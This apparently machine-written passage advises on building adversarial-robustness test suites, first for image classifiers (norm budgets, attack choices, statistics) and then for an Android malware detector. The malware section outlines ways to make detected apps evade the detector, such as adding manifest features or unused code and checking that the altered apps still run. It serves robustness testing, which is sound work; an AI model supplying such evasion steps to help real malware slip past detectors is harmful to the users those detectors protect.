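| Kind of change | Budget | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise (l2) | 0.5, plus the curve up to 2 | PDGD, Alma and APGDmin with 4,000 queries, and Square Attack at 0.5 |
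| A few pixels (l0) | 5, 10 and 20 pixels | Sparse-AutoAttack and GRS |
| Small shifts everywhere (l-infinity) | 8/255 | AutoAttack |

In l2, the ensemble has done slightly better than AutoAttack and provides the whole curve. Square Attack covers defences that hide gradients. An l2 distance of 2 equals shifting every value by about nine brightness levels out of 255, which leaves most photographs easy to recognise. Much larger budgets would make the test meaningless. Carlini points out that an l-infinity budget of 0.5, which DEEPSEC used, lets an attacker turn any image solid grey.

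The company should count whole pixels for l0, because an attacker who can alter a pixel can normally change all three of its colour values. The table therefore lists sparse-AutoAttack and GRS but not σ-zero, which minimises the number of colour values changed. Three pixel budgets are better than one, since l2-trained networks look fairly robust at five pixels and very weak at 20. The l-infinity test is less important for these attackers, but it allows comparison with published defences. AutoAttack is the better choice for this test because the ensemble was no stronger.

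The company could run all of these on 1,000 images. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two classifiers could easily be due to chance. The company should report the accuracy for each norm and the union accuracy, with limits of 0.5 in l2 distance and 20 changed pixels, because it expects both kinds of attack. Running the full Carlini-Wagner l2 attack and JSMA on about 50 of the images would help catch errors in the newer attacks.

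If the classifier has a defence, the attacks need to take it into account, as He and colleagues' attacks on feature squeezing did. An adversarial example should count as a success only if it also evades any detector. If the defence makes random choices, the attack should average gradients over several of those choices, and the evaluator should test each adversarial example repeatedly.

A lower success rate with a larger budget is a warning that an attack's search has failed, because the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. In DEEPSEC, an MNIST attack did worse with an l-infinity budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. Shirian and colleagues saw a similar result on an ImageNet network, where an l1 attack succeeded 78.8% of the time with a limit of 32/255 on the change to each value, but 63.5% of the time without that limit. More restarts are a sensible response. On another ImageNet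 network, using five runs instead of one reduced a similar gap from four points to two.

The company can save time when comparing a new classifier with an established one by first testing the new one with 4,000 queries, as Scionis and colleagues suggest. If its curve is already below the old one's 12,000-query curve, the company can reject it, because further queries can only lower the new curve. This is only a practical rule, because the old classifier could still turn out to be weaker under a different attack.

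### A suite for a malware detector

An Android malware detector like the one that Grosse and colleagues attacked, in which each feature is either present or absent, needs a different set of attacks. The evaluation needs to test only the l0 distance, since the l2 distance depends only on how many features change, and any change gives an l-infinity distance of 1. The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack and the usual version of AutoAttack are poor choices because they search through fractional values.

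The evaluator should start with malware that the detector catches, and allow the attacks to add manifest features but not to remove anything. Suitable attacks would be:

- The version of JSMA that Grosse and colleagues used, which follows the largest derivative.
- A version that tries the 50 most promising features in each round and keeps the one that actually lowers the malware score most.
- A random search in the style of Sparse-RS that swaps permitted features and keeps only improvements.
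- For a few apps, a test of every possible single addition. With about 234,000 manifest features, this takes about 234,000 passes through the network per app, but it gives an exact answer for a budget of one.

The first attack is fast, and its results can be compared with earlier ones. The second guards against misleading derivatives, and the third works even if the detector's gradients are useless.

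Running the attacks with limits of 1, 5, 10 and 20 additions would show how quickly the detector fails. Grosse and colleagues used a limit of 20. Gilmer and colleagues argue that malware authors have no particular reason to make few changes, so the evaluator should also run the attacks with no limit. The evaluator should then rebuild and run a sample of the altered apps to confirm that they still work as malware.

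Adaptive attacks have to target the whole detection system. If the developer combines several detectors, an attack should count as successful only if the combination labels the altered app harmless. If the system also examines the app's code, the evaluator should add attacks that insert unused code, since a real attacker wouldn't be limited to changing the manifest.

Other malware detectors use numerical features, and attacks on them need different limits. One dataset that Sheatsley and colleagues used describes each program by 58 features taken from a computer's memory. An l2 attack can work on such data, but the evaluator first has to put the features on comparable scales and decide which ones an attacker can change, in which direction and how far. Features that depend on each other have to change together, or the altered features will describe a program that cannot exist.
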